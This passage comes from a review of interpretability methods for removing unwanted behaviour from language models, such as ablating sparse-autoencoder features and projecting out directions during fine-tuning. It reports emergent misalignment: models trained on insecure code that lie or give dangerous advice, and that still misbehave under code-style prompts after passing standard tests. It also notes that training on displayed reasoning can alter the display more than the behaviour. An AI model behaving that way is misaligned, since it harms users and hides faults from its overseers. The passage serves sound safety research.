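Both methods also depend on someone having listed the relevant concept beforehand. The SCoBots' reliance on the opponent could be seen because the opponent was a named object and vertical distance a named relation. The robot could learn to ignore the mug's material because its designers had listed material as a concept and could edit it in an image. A longer list is more likely to include the cause but is harder to search. With four objects that can each have 29 shapes and 81 colours, there are 432 ways to change one property and about 79,000 ways to change two, and the system may have to run the policy for each.

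Testing whether an agent learned the intended goal requires situations where that goal and the suspected substitute lead to different actions. A tester can keep the opponent still in Pong, or move the goal to a different corner in the navigation task. The tester still has to think of the substitute, but doesn't have to write it as a relation or edit it in an image, so a test can cover possibilities that the correction method cannot.

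## Switching off internal features in text classifiers and language models

Deleting the opponent from a Pong agent's inputs, or a word from a film-review classifier's, changes what goes into the model. A neural network also computes intermediate quantities from its inputs, called features, which its developers don't choose or name. Some researchers have had people read a description of each feature, judge whether it is relevant to the task, and ablate (switch off) the ones that aren't. A single decision to switch off a feature affects how the model processes every input that activates it, including inputs nobody has inspected.

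### Thirty word clouds

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had crowd workers judge which features to switch off in small text classifiers. Each classifier had 30 filters that responded to phrases of two to four words. The network kept only each filter's strongest response to a text, which reduced the text to 30 numbers, called features. A final layer weighted these features to choose a class.

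To describe a feature, the software collected the training phrases that activated it and displayed them as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". In the main experiments, ten workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the final layer used the feature for, the software disabled the feature. The classifier then calculated its class probabilities as

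p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 features, W holds the final layer's weights, b holds its constants, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Q is a grid of ones, except for a column of zeros for each disabled feature. Finally, the software retrained W and b on the original data and left the filters unchanged.

A first experiment tested whether workers could judge features from word clouds. The researchers ranked the features of a restaurant-review classifier by the workers' ratings and disabled one group of ten at a time. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered accuracy most, and disabling the ten worst-rated ones raised it slightly. Since the number of disabled features was always the same, the differences came from which features were disabled, so the ratings must have contained real information. On a second task, sorting product reviews into four categories, even the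 worst-rated features were slightly useful.

The shift test used the same task as the LIME experiment described earlier, classifying newsgroup posts and then web pages as Christian or atheist. The workers' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages. Here too, the unedited classifier had relied partly on people's names.

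A classifier trained on clothing reviews had no such obvious fault, but the workers still disabled six features. One of these features responded to "my … year old", which is common in positive reviews by parents. On average, the edited classifier did a little better on reviews of music, mixed products and restaurants.

These comparisons used the unedited classifier as the baseline, not one with the same number of randomly chosen features removed. Having fewer features or retraining the final layer could therefore explain some of the gain on new data. The first experiment makes it unlikely that they explain all of it.

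### Features with two meanings

The same study also tested whether workers could reduce gender bias. One classifier sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, and tended to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. The instructions told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either job, so in this case they knew what the shortcut was. They disabled about 11 features. A measure of the difference in false-positive rates between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false-negative rates fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

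Some of the remaining features responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers had correctly judged these features relevant, but the phrases also revealed the person's gender to the classifier. One annotator then went through the word clouds again and disabled every feature in which gendered words were prominent. This reduced the bias further, and F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

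On a second task, detecting abusive messages, the original classifier too often labeled messages about women as abusive. After the workers disabled 12 features, gender bias increased on messages from both the same dataset and another one. Again, many of the remaining features mixed gender with abuse. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't establish why the bias rose, but retraining is a plausible cause. The final layer had fewer features left to fit the same biased data, so it may have put more weight on the mixed ones. The stricter policy disabled 18 of the 30 features and reduced three of the four bias scores, but it also lowered F1 by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on the other.

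In this case, even a person who reads the feature's description correctly has no good option, because keeping the feature keeps the bias and disabling it discards evidence of abuse. The number of features is also an obstacle. BERT, a language model already common in 2020, has 768 just before its final layer.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate such mixtures. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, as a sum of simpler parts:

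x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation, a list of numbers. Each v is a fixed direction, or pattern across those numbers, and each f is the strength of that direction in x. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training penalises both a large ε and a large total of the strengths. The result is usually many directions, only a few of which are active at once. These directions often correspond to something a person can name.

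In an invented example, the activation for a sentence about a nurse is 3 × "female pronoun" + 2 × "nursing" + a remainder. Ablating the first feature means changing the 3 to 0, adding the parts up again, and passing the result to the next layer, which keeps the information about nursing.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used a method called SHIFT, which switches off internal features, to correct a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The classifier had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, but in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. No labelled example could therefore show that the intended task was to predict profession rather than gender.

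For each feature, the software estimated

effect = classifier's score with the feature set to 0 − classifier's normal score

and found 67 features that mattered. The researchers then judged each one themselves, by looking at the text that activated it most and the words it made the language model more likely to produce. They ablated 55. One of these responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". Among the 12 they kept was one that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

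They tested the resulting classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The second column below shows how often the classifier's answer matched the one suggested by the person's gender, so 50% means it was no longer using gender.

| | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
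| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, final classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using the test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The fourth row shows the result of ablating the 55 features that most affected how well the classifier tracked gender, which was meant as an ideal choice. People who chose features by reading descriptions matched this result on average and did better on the worst group. Selecting features only by their effect on gender tracking may have removed some that were also useful for predicting profession, which a human judge would keep.

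The 2024 paper doesn't include a test of switching off 55 random features, but a later result suggests that doing so would have had little effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), switching off nine selected features cut a language model's accuracy on a different task from 100% to 18.4%, while switching off equally active random features left it at 93.6%. The scores in the table rule out the explanation that undermined the 2019 results on questions about pictures. A classifier that lost the shortcut and guessed would get half of each group right, but the edited one got at least 76% right in every group.

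The choice of judges is a bigger limitation. SHIFT can in principle remove shortcuts that nobody has identified beforehand, as Marks and colleagues say, but they built this shortcut themselves, so their experiment can't show whether someone else would have noticed it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on three language models, and people again looked specifically for gender-related features. However, machine-learning researchers recruited as raters gave the features most important to this task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons.

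### Removing a direction while a model learns

FIND and SHIFT edit a classifier after it has learned the shortcut. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It switches off a concept during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, so that the model generalises differently from the same data. As in SHIFT, a person first interprets candidate directions inside the model and picks those that represent something unwanted.

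The main use so far is against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave broadly. For example, models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have lied about facts and given dangerous medical advice.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe CAFT as a projection of the model's activations away from the unwanted concept. For one direction *d*, scaled to length 1, an activation *h* becomes

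h′ = h − d (d · h)

The product d · h measures how much of *h* lies along *d*, and the formula subtracts that part. If h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then d · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The new activation is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), and its product with *d* is 0. For several directions at right angles to each other, the software subtracts the part of *h* along each one. If the directions are the columns of a matrix U, the result is h′ = h − UUᵀh.

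Training sends a signal backwards through the network to determine how each part should change to reduce the error. CAFT applies the same projection to that signal. Later layers therefore can't use the concept along *d*, and training doesn't push earlier layers to represent it there. The model has to fit the training examples in some other way, ideally by learning the narrow task without the broad trait.

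CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the original experiments, according to a summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). That figure alone doesn't show that the method is useful, because an intervention that stopped the model from learning anything would reduce misalignment even more. Riché and colleagues therefore used nine sets of training data that each taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, models learned to answer in French from examples that also contained dangerous advice about extreme sports. On average, their implementation of CAFT offered a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best methods they tested, which included their own. The confidence intervals were wide.

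### Before and after the behaviour forms

Nadaf's experiments compare the two timings most directly, because they remove the same thing from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at different stages. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. The average difference in its activations gave a small set of directions representing the kind of character speaking. The only human contribution was to name the contrast, since nobody read and judged individual features.

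After fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf projected the directions out throughout fine-tuning, none were. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf instead projected the directions out after fine-tuning, as the model answered, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% confidence interval about 17% to 52%). Random directions again made no difference.

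The directions seem to have been necessary for the behaviour to form, but not for most of it to continue. Fine-tuning may have spread the behaviour to other parts of the model, or projection at answering time may be a weaker operation. Nadaf's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

The form of the intervention also matters. Nadaf tried a correction that sounds nearly the same, stopping the weights from changing along the same directions, but misalignment stayed at 26.6%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that keeping one such direction out of fine-tuning reduced misalignment in related models. But in another of their experiments, which Nadaf reports, they pushed the model away from the direction instead of removing it, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to training compensating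 for the constant push.

### Whether the information survives elsewhere

A model may also store an ablated feature's information elsewhere. When researchers ablate a component of a language model, later components often partly restore the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls this self-repair and reports a similar effect in an image model.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that a model can recover a concept after its direction is deleted. One of the models it studies passes its activations through the same layers several times. Deleting a concept's direction during the second pass had no effect on any of the 42 answers tested, because later passes recomputed the concept. Deleting a set of ten directions in the same pass left only six of the 42 answers intact. Someone who deleted only the single direction might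 have concluded that it didn't matter.

Models don't always have a backup for the connections an ablation removes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four language models use to distinguish living things from objects, removed them, and searched the rest of each model for a replacement. The best replacement recovered less than 0.05% of the original performance. Since a backup may or may not exist, each ablation needs its own test for one.

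SHIFT includes a fairly demanding test of this kind. After ablating the 55 features, the researchers retrained the final classifier on the original biographies, in which gender still predicted the answer perfectly. If much usable information about gender had survived, the classifier could have relied on it again, but its answers matched gender only 52.0% of the time. The features people chose must have covered nearly all the gender information this simple final classifier could use.

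FIND's classifiers did retain the information, in the features that mixed gender with work or abuse. One of Nadaf's edits also failed to remove the information it targeted. Nadaf tried to remove the persona directions from a model's weights, then measured how strongly he had to inject them to bring back misalignment. The edited model required no stronger an injection than the unedited one. When he extracted the directions again, about 97% of what he found lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on the model misbehaving in an ordinary test.

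### Whether further training brings the behaviour back

In SHIFT, retraining changed only the final classifier, while the language model stayed frozen with the ablations in place. Training the whole model afterwards gives it many more ways to restore what the ablations removed.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They suppressed a behaviour that the models had learned earlier by building a projection into the weights:

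W′ = W − ddᵀW

W is a set of weights that writes to the model's activations, and the edited version can no longer write along *d*. For two of the models, they used a weaker edit that subtracts only part of what W writes along *d*. On average, the behaviour appeared in 90% of test answers before the edit and 6% after it. They then fine-tuned the models on a general question-and-answer dataset in which roughly 0.1% of examples showed the behaviour, and the behaviour returned to 61% of answers.

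Across all the experiments, further training restored on average only 0.4% of what the edits had changed, so the weights had hardly recovered their ability to write along *d*. The models had found another way to produce the same behaviour. Anyone who checked only that the edit was still in place would have wrongly concluded that the correction still worked. Training with a reward model, which put weaker pressure on the behaviour, left it at 7%.

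Glass and colleagues found that a small fraction of the training examples was enough to restore most of the behaviour. They did not ablate a shortcut, but the result is worrying for shortcuts too, since nearly every example in a dataset with a shortcut may reinforce it. Retraining on the same data could therefore undo the correction, as in the earlier hospital archive example.

Blocking features during training doesn't fully avoid the problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, let the model keep its features but penalised it for strengthening the ones that cause misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the extra cost is

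λ × max(0, current activation − original activation)²

If such a feature rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09 before multiplying by λ. If it instead falls to 0.1, there is no penalty. Software chose the features by checking that strengthening each one made a normal model misbehave and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

Across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, but misalignment returned with longer fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had shifted to other features or layers with the same effect. Nadaf reports that his complete projection remained effective after a second pass through the data. This may be because a projection removes the directions outright, while a penalty can be outweighed, but the two studies also used different models and directions.

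### What else an ablation removes

How much an ablation harms wanted behaviours depends on how much they share with the unwanted one. Ablating SHIFT's 55 features seems to have weakened the classifier's ability to recognise professions, because retraining the final step raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 93.1%. This matches the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, so the lost ability was easy to recover in this case.

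In Nadaf's experiment, the projection that prevented misalignment also removed the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, as the model's score for giving the narrow kind of bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0. Losing that behaviour is harmless in itself, but the result leaves open whether the projection blocked misalignment specifically or the ability to play any bad character. A model that can't represent a reckless speaker might also be worse at writing fiction or recognising dangerous advice, and Nadaf did not test general abilities.

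BLOCK-EM preserved much more of the trained ability. Its models were also trained to give bad advice in one field, and their success at this fell by only 4.1% in relative terms, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This suggests that the narrow and broad behaviour are at least partly separable. It also suggests a trade-off, since this gentler method did not hold up under longer training.

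### Training on behaviour alone

Developers can also skip explanations and train a model directly on good behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a misaligned model still misbehaved in some contexts after this kind of safety training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same in a smaller experiment. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests for misalignment, but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked them to format the answer as Python code. The tests missed this because nothing in them resembled the code that had caused the problem.

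Training on a model's displayed reasoning can likewise alter the display more than the behaviour.

Working on internal features doesn't guarantee a better result. When Nadaf gave the model with edited weights a prompt that resembled an instruction to behave badly, its preference for misaligned answers rose past the threshold he had set for the behaviour's return. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o, trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. An ablated model also needs testing with prompts that resemble the data from which it learned the unwanted behaviour.
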